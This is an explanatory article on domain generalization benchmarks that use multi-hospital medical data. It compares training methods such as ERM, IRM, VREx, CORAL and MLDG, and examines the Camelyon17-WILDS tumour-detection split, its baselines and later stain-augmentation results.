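# Domain generalization benchmarks built from multi-hospital medical data

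## What a held-out-hospital benchmark tests, and the methods it compares

A domain generalization benchmark built from multi-hospital medical data measures how well a machine-learning model works at a hospital that supplied none of its training data. Researchers gather labelled examples from several hospitals, such as tissue slides marked as tumour or normal, or chest X-rays with their diagnoses. They train a model on data from some of the hospitals and test it on data from another. A domain is a source of data with its own distribution, in this field usually one hospital, hospital system or imaging site. Domain generalization means training a model on several domains so that it performs well on a new one it has no data from.

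Clinical models are often trained on data from one large urban hospital and then used elsewhere. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) cite earlier studies of chest X-rays, MRI and pathology slides in which performance fell significantly when a model was moved from one institution to another. Researchers have proposed many training methods to prevent this drop. The benchmarks mainly test whether these methods do better than ordinary training on the pooled data from all the training hospitals.

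### The task and its score

Each training hospital $e$, from 1 to $m$, supplies pairs of an input $x$ (an image, say) and a label $y$. A model with parameters $\theta$ turns $x$ into a prediction $f_\theta(x)$, and a loss function $\ell$ measures how bad that prediction is. The risk at a hospital is the expected loss over its data distribution $P_e$:

$$R_e(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}\,[\ell(f_\theta(x), y)]$$

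The developer knows which hospital each example came from, and most domain generalization methods depend on this information. Training uses no data from the held-out hospital, not even unlabeled images. Some benchmarks also reserve a validation hospital, whose data is used only to choose among candidate models.

Domain adaptation is an easier task than domain generalization, because the developer may also train on data from the test hospital, usually without labels. In subpopulation shift, every group appears in the training data and only the proportions change, as when a group that was rare in training makes up more of the test set.

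The theory behind several methods sets a stricter goal than any benchmark can measure. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) seek the model with the lowest worst-case risk across all possible environments, including unobserved ones. A benchmark instead measures the risk at one held-out hospital, or the average risk over a few hospitals held out in turn. A good score is therefore weak evidence of how a model would perform at the hospital where it does worst.

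Researchers usually report an in-distribution (ID) score, from new patients at the training hospitals, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) score, from the held-out hospital. The gap between the two can overstate the effect of changing hospitals if the held-out hospital treats harder cases, because even a model trained there would score lower. In *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets with real changes of domain, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) recommend keeping the test data fixed and changing only the training data, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the domain change. Zhang and colleagues do something similar with two oracles, which are reference models trained with data from the held-out hospital. One trains on that hospital alone and the other on all hospitals together. They treat the oracles' scores as an informal ceiling for methods without access to that hospital.

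### What changes from one hospital to the next

Hospitals may use different scanners, and the same heart looks brighter or grainier on an MRI machine from another maker or one with a stronger magnet. Staining also differs in pathology, where laboratories dye tissue before looking at it under the microscope. A longer bath or another batch of dye turns the same cells from pink to purple. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work that found staining to be the main source of variation between hospitals in data like theirs.

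Patients also differ between hospitals. A specialist cancer centre receives larger, later-stage tumours than a district hospital that runs a screening programme. Disease prevalence can differ even where the disease looks the same. Pneumonia might appear in one in twenty X-rays at an outpatient clinic and one in four at an intensive-care unit. Labelling practice is the least visible difference. One hospital may record "cancer" only after a biopsy, while another takes the label from the radiologist's report.

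Some of these differences do more harm than others. A new scanner mostly changes the distribution of the images, $x$, without changing the correct label for each image. This is called covariate shift. A new labelling rule changes the distribution of the label $y$ given $x$, which is called concept shift. The two can also combine. Suppose one hospital sends tissue from its cancer surgeons to a separate laboratory that uses a darker stain. Dark colour is then associated with tumour at that hospital only because of the stain. This makes colour a spurious feature, one whose link with the label differs between hospitals.

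### A stain that predicts tumour at two hospitals and misleads at a third

Arjovsky and colleagues built a small test of this situation, Colored MNIST, by colouring handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection red or green. In a hypothetical tissue-slide version with the same numbers, a model must decide whether a patch contains tumour using only the tissue's shape and its stain colour. Shape gives the right label 75% of the time at every hospital. Colour gives the right label 90% of the time at hospital A and 80% at hospital B, which supply equal amounts of training data. At the held-out hospital the link between colour and label is reversed, so colour gives the right label only 10% of the time.

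| Rule | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pooled training data | Held-out hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow stain colour | 90% | 80% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow tissue shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimizes the average loss over the pooled data. With $n_e$ examples from hospital $e$ and $N$ in total, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{m} n_e R_e(\theta)$$

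Colour is right for 85% of the pooled patches and shape for 75%, so a model that can use only one cue will use colour. Letting the model use both does not help. If half the patches at each hospital contain tumour and the two cues' errors are independent given the true label, colour gives odds of about 5.7 to 1 and shape gives odds of 3 to 1. When they disagree, the combined odds favour colour by about 1.9 to 1. The best possible predictor for the pooled data therefore always follows colour, and shape affects only its confidence. More patients from A and B would not change this. The model is wrong on 90% of patches at the new hospital.

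The only sign in the training data that colour may fail elsewhere is that it is more reliable at A than at B, while shape is equally reliable at both. A penalty on differences between hospitals should therefore move the model from colour to shape. This switch lowers accuracy at the training hospitals from 85% to 75% but raises it by 65 points at the held-out hospital. If colour had been right 85% of the time there too, the switch would have lowered accuracy there by 10 points.

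### Five objectives that use hospital labels

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) replaces the average with the worst case. It minimizes the loss at whichever training hospital currently fares worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{e} R_e(\theta)$$

The worst-case objective protects a small or difficult hospital whose errors have little effect on the pooled average. It doesn't solve the stain problem, because it also favours colour, whose worst error rate is 20%, at hospital B, while shape's is 25% at every hospital. Its guarantee covers only mixtures of the training hospitals. Colour is right at least 80% of the time in any mixture of A and B, so the guarantee doesn't extend to a hospital where colour is right 10% of the time.

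Group DRO has a second difficulty with large neural networks. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, observed that these networks can fit every training example almost perfectly. The worst group's training loss is then already near zero, leaving the objective little to improve. On a set of celebrity photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as the spurious feature, ERM and Group DRO both scored 41.1% on the worst group under standard settings. A far stronger penalty on large weights kept the networks from fitting the data perfectly, and Group DRO then scored 86.7% while ERM scored 37.8%. All those groups were present in training, so the result concerns subpopulation shift, but it still means that a benchmark running Group DRO with default settings may not test the method fairly.

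Invariant risk minimization (IRM), the method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed along with the coloured digits, splits the model into two parts. A featurizer $\Phi$ turns the image into features, and a classifier $w$ on top turns the features into a prediction. The requirement is that one and the same classifier be the best available for every training hospital at once. Checking this directly would mean solving a separate optimization for each hospital inside the main one. The practical version fixes the classifier at the number 1 and checks whether any hospital would gain from changing it:

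$$\min_\Phi \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} \Big( R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\, R_e(w\cdot\Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

The gradient is the slope of hospital $e$'s risk at $w = 1$. A slope of zero means the fixed classifier is optimal for that hospital. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much invariance counts relative to accuracy.

A model that uses only colour and has learned the pooled confidence of 85% is underconfident at hospital A, where colour is right 90% of the time, and overconfident at hospital B. With the usual logarithmic loss, the slope is −0.087 at A and +0.087 at B. The two slopes cancel in the pooled average, so ERM can stop at this model, but IRM squares each slope separately, so its penalty stays positive. A model that uses only shape, with 75% confidence, has a slope of zero at both hospitals.

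IRM's mathematical guarantee covers only linear models, and it requires the number of training environments to grow with the number of parameters in the featurizer. Arjovsky and colleagues could not prove a counterpart for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in their digit experiment. Hospital benchmarks train very large networks on data from a handful of hospitals. Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that invariance adds little when people label images by looking at them, because the relation between image and label is then often the same everywhere and ERM is likely to work well. This reasoning does not apply to an X-ray whose label comes from a later biopsy.

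Variance risk extrapolation (VREx) goes for the risks themselves. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, add the variance of the hospital risks to their sum:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta) + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big)$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ERM, apart from how large hospitals are weighted. A larger $\beta$ pushes the model toward equal risk at every training hospital, even if that risk is high. The reasoning is that if risk rises from hospital A to hospital B, it may rise further at a third hospital that differs from A in the same way but by more. A model with equal risks at A and B shows no such trend. Using error rates as the risk, colour gives 0.10 and 0.20, which sum to 0.30 with a variance of 0.0025. Shape gives 0.25 at both hospitals, which sums to 0.50 with no variance.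 Shape therefore has the lower objective of the two once $\beta$ exceeds 80. Rules that combine the cues fall in between, so complete reliance on shape requires an even larger $\beta$.

VREx works poorly when one hospital is inherently harder to predict than the others. If one site has noisier labels, which is a real concern with medical data, no model can bring its risk down to the level of the others, so VREx can reduce the variance term only by making predictions worse at the other sites. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge this and note that IRM handles such cases better.

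Correlation alignment (CORAL) compares the features that the network computes at different hospitals and pays no attention to the labels. Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, designed it for adaptation: their loss measures the distance between the feature covariances of a labelled source and an unlabelled target. Benchmarks for unseen hospitals apply the idea to pairs of training hospitals instead, and match means as well as covariances. Up to scaling constants, with $\mu_e$ and $C_e$ for the mean and covariance of the features at hospital $e$, the objective is

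$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{e} R_e(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{e<e'} \Big( \|\mu_e-\mu_{e'}\|^2 + \|C_e-C_{e'}\|_F^2 \Big)$$

where the last term adds up the squared differences between matrix entries. The loss term has to be there, because a network that mapped every image to the same point would satisfy the penalty perfectly and predict nothing. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2016) names a further limit: means and covariances can agree while finer structure in the features does not.

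CORAL suits a uniform difference in staining, where every slide from one laboratory is a shade darker. It does not suit the reversed stain. The colour errors are symmetric, so half the patches at each hospital are dark. A colour feature therefore has the same mean and variance at A and B, and CORAL does not penalise it. CORAL does slightly penalise a network that uses both colour and shape, because the two cues agree on 70% of patches at A and 65% at B, but the network can avoid this penalty by dropping shape. Differences in prevalence also cause problems. If tumours are five times as common at one hospital, any feature that detects them should have a different average there, and forcing the averages together damages a good feature. Krueger and colleagues make this objection to adversarial feature matching, a related method, and it also applies to CORAL.

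Meta-learning imitates the test during training. In meta-learning for domain generalization (MLDG), which Li, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Generalize*, introduced, each training step begins by setting aside one or more of the training hospitals. The algorithm computes the loss $F$ on the remaining hospitals and takes a trial step of size $\alpha$ that would reduce it. It then measures the loss $G$ of the updated model on the hospitals set aside. Finally it returns to the original parameters and makes the real update, using the gradient of both losses together:

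$$\min_\theta \; F(\theta) + \beta\, G\big(\theta - \alpha \nabla F(\theta)\big)$$

*From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) spells out the same steps for predicting adverse events in intensive care. If the trial step helped the hospitals in use but hurt the one set aside, that damage shows up in the gradient and the real update corrects for it. An approximation for small steps makes the effect plainer:

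$$F(\theta) + \beta\, G(\theta) - \alpha\beta\, \nabla F(\theta)\cdot\nabla G(\theta)$$

The last term rewards parameter settings at which both groups of hospitals improve in the same direction. This isn't enough to stop the model from relying on stain colour. A first step towards using colour, learned at A, also lowers the loss at B, where colour predicts the correct label 80% of the time. The two directions diverge only when the model's confidence in colour exceeds what the data at B support, and by then colour already determines the prediction.

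So of the five methods, only IRM and VREx are aimed at a reversed correlation. Results on Colored MNIST give this limited support. When Krueger and colleagues tested models on digits with the colour correlation reversed, ERM scored 17.1%, the Group DRO objective 22.3%, IRM 66.9% and VREx 68.7%. A model trained on greyscale images, which could not use colour, scored 73.0%. However, the IRM and VREx settings were tuned on the test set, which is not possible for a hospital awaiting its first model.

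### Augmentation

Augmentation changes the training images but not the objective. During training, the software randomly flips or crops each image or shifts its colours, and keeps the label. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes this as removing features, because the more heavily training varies a property, the less a model can gain from relying on it.

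Random recolouring works by making colour a less reliable cue during training. If the software gives half the training patches a random stain, colour predicts the correct label for 85% of the untouched half and 50% of the other, or 67.5% overall. Shape is correct for 75%, so a model trained with ERM on the altered images relies on shape whenever the cues conflict, and scores 75% at the held-out hospital. This requires no penalty or record of which hospital each patch came from, but the developer has to know that colour is the problem. Targeted augmentation alters only what the developer believes to vary spuriously between hospitals, so its success depends on whether that belief is correct. Where stain intensity carries diagnostic information, recolouring destroys that as well.

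Augmentation can be combined with any of the objectives above, so an experiment that uses it with the new method but not with ERM also measures the effect of the augmentation.

### Model selection and DomainBed

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the weight of a penalty and when to stop training. In ordinary machine learning, a developer tries many settings and keeps those that do best on data resembling the test data. No such data exist for an unseen hospital. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a domain generalization method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, and they ran every method under three such rules in DomainBed, the testbed they released in 2020.

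Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training hospital's data, pools these parts and keeps the model with the highest accuracy on them. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation leaves out each training hospital in turn, trains a model on the others with the same settings and scores it on the hospital left out. The settings with the best average score are then used to train a final model on all the training hospitals. Test-domain validation chooses the model using labelled data from the held-out hospital. DomainBed let each method check its accuracy on this data only 20 times, once per choice of settings, with no early stopping, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state that this is not a valid way to benchmark. They call it oracle selection, although it uses the held-out hospital's data only to choose among models, whereas a true oracle trains on that data.

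The stain example shows how much the result depends on the selection rule. Suppose a penalty produces a model that follows shape. Training-domain validation would reject it because it scores 75% and a colour model scores 85%. Leave-one-domain-out would also reject it, because colour learned at A scores 80% at B and colour learned at B scores 90% at A, which again averages 85%. Choosing correctly requires data from a hospital where colour fails. A separate validation hospital, which Koh and colleagues use for tumour detection, helps if colour fails there too.

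DomainBed's results on Colored MNIST follow this pattern. With training-domain validation, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0%. With test-domain validation, IRM rose to 70.2% and ERM to 58.5%, while CORAL and MLDG scored about the same as ERM, at 57.6% and 58.4%. (These figures average over all three digit domains, each held out in turn, so they are not directly comparable with the 17% and 67% above.) IRM's advantage appeared only with test-domain validation, so a developer without test data could not have found it.

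The other six datasets contained ordinary images: rotated digits, photographs of objects from different collections, sketches and cartoons of the same objects, and animals caught by wildlife cameras in different places. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested nine algorithms with 20 random settings each and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks. VREx was not in the first release. The other methods relevant here had the following average accuracies over all seven datasets.

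| Method | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Test-domain validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| MLDG | 66.8% | 64.2% | 69.1% |

No algorithm beat ERM by more than one point under any of the rules. IRM's small lead in the last column comes entirely from Colored MNIST. Over the other six datasets, ERM averages 70.7% under test-domain validation and IRM about 69%. Krueger and colleagues later ran VREx with training-domain validation on the four datasets that needed the least compute, and the results were similarly close. VREx scored 85.8% and ERM 85.7% on PACS, a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, while on household objects VREx scored 66.7% and ERM 67.5%.

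More surprisingly, this plain baseline also exceeded the best published results on four standard datasets, including PACS, where the previous best was 84.5%. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that the improvement came from a larger network, strong augmentation, careful tuning and, for the rotated digits, more training data. They did not claim to have refuted earlier work, since other methods might improve with the same changes. Still, much of the progress reported until then could have come from comparing well-tuned new methods with neglected baselines.

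The finding held when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz extended the comparison to fourteen algorithms for the published version. Vedantam, Lopez-Paz and Schwab (2021) set out to explain ERM's strong performance in *An Empirical Investigation of Domain Generalization with Empirical Risk Minimizers*. In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, Yu (2024) warned that test data can still leak into the choice of settings under DomainBed's rules, and recommended scoring each trained model on several test domains instead of one.

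Because of DomainBed, researchers came to hospital data expecting that a well-tuned ERM model would be hard to beat and that any claimed gain would first face questions about tuning. DomainBed's creators also had doubts about its datasets. They remarked that anyone who needs to classify cartoons would simply label a few, and they named medical imaging across hospitals as a more realistic test. Koh and colleagues included such a test, the tumour-detection task Camelyon17-WILDS, in their collection. Zhang and colleagues adapted the DomainBed software to chest X-rays and intensive-care records.

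## Camelyon17-WILDS: tumour detection at a fifth hospital

In Camelyon17-WILDS, developers train a model to recognise breast cancer in lymph-node tissue from three Dutch hospitals, choose its settings using data from a fourth, and report its accuracy at a fifth. Koh and colleagues took the slides from CAMELYON17, a 2017 public contest whose organisers held out no hospital, and redefined both the task and the data split.

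### From staging patients to labelling patches

Breast cancer usually spreads first to the lymph nodes in the armpit. Surgeons remove the nodes that the tumour drains into, and a laboratory cuts them into slices a few micrometres thick. Technicians stain the slices with haematoxylin and eosin, two dyes that bring out the cell nuclei and the general tissue structure, and a pathologist searches them under the microscope for tumour cells. In *1399 H&E-stained sentinel lymph node sections of breast cancer patients*, Litjens, Bandi and colleagues (2018) count lymph node metastases among the most important factors in prognosis.

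For the contest described in *From Detection of Individual Metastases to Classification of Lymph Node Status* (Bándi, Geessink and colleagues, 2018), the organisers gathered 1,000 slides from five centres: the university hospitals of Nijmegen and Utrecht, two other hospitals in Nijmegen and Arnhem, and a pathology laboratory in Hengelo. Entrants wrote software to assign each patient a stage, which depends on how many nodes contain metastases and how large these are. The CAMELYON17 website defines macro-metastases as larger than 2 mm, and micro-metastases as smaller than that but either larger than 0.2 mm or made up of more than 200 cells. Anything smaller counts as isolated tumour cells. To give each centre a similar mix of stages, the organisers created artificial patients, each made up of five slides from different real patients at the same centre.

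All five centres supplied slides for both training and testing, so the contest did not measure how software would perform at an unfamiliar hospital. Koh and colleagues built a test that did, but they could use only 50 of the contest's 1,000 slides, ten from each centre. These were the only slides on which pathologists had outlined every tumour, and a patch needs such an outline to get a label.

A slide at full resolution measures roughly 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, far too many for an ordinary image network. Koh and colleagues shrank each side to a quarter of its length and cut the result into patches of 96 by 96 pixels, each covering a square of tissue about a tenth of a millimetre wide. A patch counts as tumour if any of its central 32 by 32 pixels lies inside a pathologist's outline, and as normal if none does and normal tissue fills at least 20% of that central region. They discarded the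 remaining patches, which show mostly empty glass. A new patch starts every 32 pixels, so neighbouring patches overlap but their central regions do not.

Nearly every slide has more normal tissue than tumour. Koh and colleagues kept almost all the tumour patches, then drew normal patches at random until each hospital had as many normal patches as tumour patches in each part of the split. Random guessing therefore scores about 50%, which makes plain accuracy a reasonable measure.

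The balancing also removes differences in disease prevalence between hospitals. Labelling practice hardly varies either, because the outlines come from the contest's own annotation and not from each hospital's records. The remaining differences are in the images and come from staining, scanning and the patients' tissue, so the benchmark is close to a pure case of covariate shift.

### Three hospitals for training, one for tuning, one for the score

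| Part of the data | Source | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three hospitals | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three hospitals | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | Fourth hospital | 10 | 34,904 |
| Test | Fifth hospital | 10 | 85,054 |

The fifth hospital has more than twice as many patches as the fourth because its slides contain more tumour and the dataset includes one normal patch for each tumour patch. Koh and colleagues chose it as the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive. The benchmark is therefore likely to be harder than one with a randomly chosen test hospital, and its scores are a poor guide to performance at the average new hospital.

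The ID validation set has a different weakness, which is that its patches come from the slides used in training rather than from new patients. Because patches overlap, a validation patch can share two-thirds of its area with a training patch. A model can therefore do well by recognising tissue that mostly appeared in its training data. ERM reached 98.7% on this set when its settings were tuned on it. Koh and colleagues provide no ID test set because, they argue, nobody in practice would have labels for a random selection of patches from a slide and none for the rest.

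### The original baselines

Koh and colleagues trained DenseNet-121, a standard 121-layer image network, from random initial weights. They tried nine combinations of learning rate and weight penalty with ERM, trained for five passes through the data, and kept the settings and stopping time with the best accuracy at the fourth hospital. They reused ERM's learning rate and weight penalty for the other methods. They then ran each method ten times with different random seeds, which change the initial weights and the order of the training examples. The table gives mean accuracies, with standard deviations over the ten runs in brackets.

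| Method | ID validation | OOD validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.2% (5.2) | 84.9% (3.1) | 70.3% (6.4) |
| Group DRO | 93.7% (5.2) | 85.5% (2.2) | 68.4% (7.3) |
| IRM | 91.6% (7.7) | 86.2% (1.4) | 64.2% (8.1) |
| CORAL | 95.4% (3.6) | 86.2% (1.4) | 59.5% (7.7) |

ERM scores 23 points lower at the test hospital than on ID validation. The three methods designed to help score slightly above ERM at the validation hospital but below it at the test hospital. A developer who picked a method by its score at the validation hospital would have chosen IRM or CORAL and ended up with a worse model than ERM. Part of the drop from the validation hospital to the test hospital is an artefact, because stopping training at the best accuracy at the validation hospital inflates that accuracy.

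With ten runs each, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 3 points. Group DRO's deficit of 1.9 points is well within the noise. IRM's deficit of 6.1 points is suggestive, and only CORAL's, at 10.8 points, is clear. The standard errors cover only variation across random seeds, and the ranking can change at another test hospital.

CORAL scores less than ten points above guessing, which is odd because the conditions ought to suit it. Staining is probably the main difference between these hospitals, and balancing gives every hospital the same share of tumour, which removes the usual objection to matching average features across hospitals. The score may be low because features that match across three hospitals need not match at a fifth, especially one chosen because it looks different.

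The tuning further complicates the comparison. Koh and colleagues tried three penalty weights for CORAL (0.1, 1 and 10) and four for IRM (1, 10, 100 and 1,000). For both methods, the smallest weight gave the best accuracy at the validation hospital, so an even smaller one might have done better. At a weight of zero, both methods become ERM with each hospital weighted equally. The comparison therefore used the mildest version of each method that they tried.

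ERM also had an advantage because Koh and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight penalty for it and reused those values for the other methods. DomainBed ran a separate random search for each method. Doing the same here might have narrowed the gaps, so the table is stronger evidence that the other methods bring no easy gain than that they hurt performance.

### One slide from the test hospital

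The fall from 93.2% to 70.3% may have causes other than the change of hospital. Tissue from the fifth hospital might be harder for any model to classify, and the ID patches are unusually easy. Koh and colleagues therefore ran a control that kept the test data fixed. They moved one of the test hospital's ten slides, chosen at random, into the training set and trained ERM again. On the other nine slides, the original model's accuracy was 71.0% (standard deviation 6.3) and the retrained model's was 82.9% (9.8).

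The slide held about 6% of the test patches, roughly 5,000, and made up less than 2% of the enlarged training set. One more slide from a familiar hospital probably would not have gained 12 points, because the model already had ten slides from each. Much of the original error must therefore have come from the model's unfamiliarity with the fifth hospital rather than from inherently difficult tissue.

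This setup, which Koh and colleagues call mixed-to-test, is a weak form of oracle because only one of its 31 training slides comes from the test hospital. They needed that hospital's other slides for testing, and they expect that a model with ample training data from the hospital could score above 82.9%. If so, the change of hospital lowers accuracy by at least 12 points. The cause of the remaining 10-point gap between the mixed model and the ID score is less clear. More slides from the fifth hospital might close it, but that hospital's tissue may also be somewhat harder to classify, and the overlap between training and validation patches inflates the ID score.

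The control cannot show what made the fifth hospital unfamiliar to the model. A slide reflects its hospital's stain, scanner and tissue preparation together, and the model could have learned from any of them. The evidence that staining was responsible comes from earlier work that Koh and colleagues cite. The result also depends on a single slide, and a different one might have helped more or less. Even with that slide, performance varied more between runs than before, so some runs must still have done badly.

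If a pathologist at a hospital about to install such a model can outline the tumours on one slide, retraining with that slide may help more than any of the three methods did. Labelling lymph nodes takes a specialist, though, and a developer who sells to many hospitals may not be able to retrain the model for each one.

### Two leaderboard tracks

Bándi and colleagues review twelve contest entries, most of which already used heavy colour augmentation to handle variation in stain. Two teams instead used stain normalization, which adjusts all images to a common range of colours. Eight of the twelve started from pretrained networks, most of which had first been trained to classify everyday photographs in the ImageNet collection.

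Koh and colleagues cite an earlier experiment, on a variant built from the same slides, in which specialized stain augmentation closed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy. This result is useful for pathology, but it makes the dataset less suitable for comparing training algorithms. If recolouring the images removes most of the drop, a high score may reflect only the developer's knowledge that stain was the problem. That knowledge would not help with most other WILDS datasets, such as those of online comments or computer code.

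They therefore divided the leaderboard into two tracks. The first is for general-purpose algorithms. Entrants may not use colour augmentation or any other technique specific to colour, and they must train their networks from scratch. The second track allows colour-specific techniques and pretrained networks. Both tracks require results from ten random seeds, while most WILDS datasets require three, because accuracy at the test hospital varies so much from run to run.

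The ban on pretraining has a similar purpose. A network pretrained on a large, varied collection of photographs may be less sensitive to colour before it is trained on any slides. If it then does well at the fifth hospital, it is unclear how much of that performance is due to the training method. Yu later suggested relaxing the ban to allow self-supervised weights, which are learned from images without human labels, and argued that this still allows a fairly accurate test of OOD performance.

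Bándi and colleagues believed that pretraining made little difference to the final result, because they had concluded from an earlier contest, CAMELYON16, that it only speeds up training. But that contest used slides from just two centres and held out neither, so the finding may not apply to a new hospital.

These rules make the first track a cleaner but less realistic experiment. The baselines above follow them, so ERM's 70.3% is the accuracy of a network without two tools that most of the contest's entrants considered routine. Later models that use those tools score far higher, so 70.3% should not be read as the accuracy a competent pathology group should expect at a new hospital.

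According to the WILDS website, version 2.0 of the benchmark adds unlabelled data to eight of the datasets and leaves the labelled data and metrics unchanged, so scores from before and after the update are comparable. The natural source of unlabelled data for Camelyon17-WILDS is the contest's other 950 slides, which come from the same five hospitals but have no tumour outlines. Training on the test hospital's unlabelled slides would be domain adaptation, however, so the scores would not be comparable with the baselines above.

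### How far the task is from diagnosis

Koh and colleagues assess the realism of a benchmark separately for its data, its task and metric, and its split. The Camelyon17-WILDS split is realistic, since developers often train models on data from a few hospitals and hope to sell them to others. The task is less realistic, because a pathologist has to decide whether a patient's cancer has spread and how far, and accuracy on patches is only loosely related to that decision.

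One reason is that large tumours dominate the score. The central region of a patch is about 0.03 mm wide, so a round metastasis 2 mm across covers more than 3,000 such regions, while one 0.2 mm across touches only about 50. A model could therefore miss every small metastasis with almost no loss of accuracy. In the contest, however, the leading entries differed little on macro-metastases, and Bándi and colleagues attribute most of the difference in ranking to how well the top two detected micro-metastases.

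The contest's own score was for whole patients. It measured agreement between the predicted and true stage with a weighted kappa,

$$\kappa = \frac{D_e - D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared distance between the two stages and $D_e$ is the distance that chance agreement would produce. A perfect entry scores 1 and guessing scores 0. Because the distances are squared, an error of two stages counts four times as much as an error of one.

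The winning entry reached 0.90 and gave 76 of the 100 test patients the correct stage. It also labelled as negative ten slides with micro-metastases and four with macro-metastases, which Bándi and colleagues call an unacceptable error in clinical practice. It correctly labelled only 11.4% of slides whose largest deposit was isolated tumour cells, and a patch score does not measure slide-level errors like these.

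The benchmark's artificial balance between tumour and normal patches hides the problem of false alarms. If tissue covers a tenth of a slide, cutting the slide up as the benchmark does yields about 120,000 patches. A model that is right on 99% of normal patches would look excellent on the benchmark, but on a slide without any tumour it would raise about 1,200 false alarms, many times the 50 or so patches that a small metastasis touches. To reduce false alarms, most of the contest's entrants turned the patch predictions into a map of the slide, measured features such as the number and size of suspicious areas, and trained a second classifier to judge the slide as a whole. Both leading entries still mistook a nerve for a metastasis and flagged a scrap of breast tissue that had contaminated a slide during preparation.

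Shrinking the slides also removes detail. Each pixel in the benchmark covers about a micrometre of tissue, whereas the eight best contest entries used pixels a quarter or half as wide. Bándi and colleagues think this finer detail is probably necessary for good performance. Some errors on Camelyon17-WILDS may therefore come from blurred cells, both at hospitals in the training data and at new ones.

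The benchmark also contains less evidence than its number of patches suggests. The test set has 85,054 patches, but they come from ten slides and so from at most ten patients. Patches from one slide share the same stain and usually the same tumour, so a model that fails on one will probably fail on many. Slides with large tumours also count for more. Ten slides are too few to show how well a model performs on a rare type of cancer or an unusual patient, and repeating the training with new seeds doesn't change that. Koh and colleagues warn developers against overfitting to this one test hospital and advise them to keep its data for the final evaluation.

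All five centres are in the Netherlands, two of them in the same city. The slides from both Nijmegen hospitals and from Arnhem went through the same scanner, so those three centres differ in staining, preparation and patients but not in scanner. Koh and colleagues mention other differences that may arise where a pathology model is used, including older or sicker patients and countries where people are more or less susceptible to particular cancers. Fifty slides from one small country can cover little of that range.

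## What raised the Camelyon17 score: colour augmentation, pretraining and tuning

Models trained on the same three hospitals now classify more than 90% of the fifth hospital's patches correctly, up from 70.3% for the original ERM baseline. Developers have reached this level by varying the colours of the training images roughly as staining varies between laboratories, or by starting from a pretrained network and fine-tuning it gently. The leaderboard's general-purpose track bans both methods. General-purpose methods such as LISA and Fish, which use hospital labels but no knowledge of staining, have gained at most about nine points. None of the scores below comes from a model that saw images from the test hospital during training.

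### Separating the dyes and changing each one

Stain augmentation relies on a simple law of optics, the Beer–Lambert law: the light that passes through stained tissue falls exponentially with the amount of dye in its way. The negative logarithm of a pixel's brightness is therefore a sum of contributions from the dyes, and software can solve for the amount of each. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, use a version that Tellez and colleagues had developed for pathology. For a pixel $x$ with red, green and blue values, the first step computes the dye amounts

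$$S = -\log(x)\,M^{-1}$$

where each row of the fixed matrix $M$ records how strongly one dye absorbs the three colours of light. The rows stand for haematoxylin, eosin and a brown dye called DAB. These slides contain no DAB, but a third row is needed to make the matrix invertible. The second step multiplies the dye amounts by a random factor $\alpha$ between $1-\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$ and adds a random shift $\beta$ between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$. The third step turns the altered amounts back into a colour:

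$$x' = \exp\!\big[-(\alpha S + \beta)\,M\big]$$

The changes can be small. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and no shift, a pixel that let through 50% of the light now lets through between 47% and 54%. The same random numbers apply to the whole patch, so the cells keep their shape and arrangement, and the label stays the same.

Colour does a lot of harm on Camelyon17 even though every hospital has equal numbers of tumour and normal patches. Gao and colleagues plotted the colours of the two classes at the three training hospitals and found that a model could separate them to some extent with a cut-off on average colour, probably because tumours are dense with cell nuclei, which take up haematoxylin. If so, a cut-off learned from three laboratories can be wrong for the fifth hospital's stain even if the link between colour and label does not reverse there, as it does in Colored MNIST.

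Gao and colleagues compared this augmentation, which they call stain jitter, with eight other training methods. They used the standard DenseNet-121 with random initial weights, gave each method ten tuning runs, chose settings using data from the validation hospital and then trained 20 models per method. The table shows mean accuracies from the appendix to *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, with standard errors in brackets.

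| Training | Test hospital | ID validation |
|---|---|---|
| Stain jitter | 90.5% (0.9) | 96.7% (0.1) |
| RandAugment | 75.3% (1.7) | 94.9% (1.0) |
| LISA | 73.6% (1.4) | 91.0% (1.6) |
| MixUp | 69.4% (2.1) | 86.9% (2.2) |
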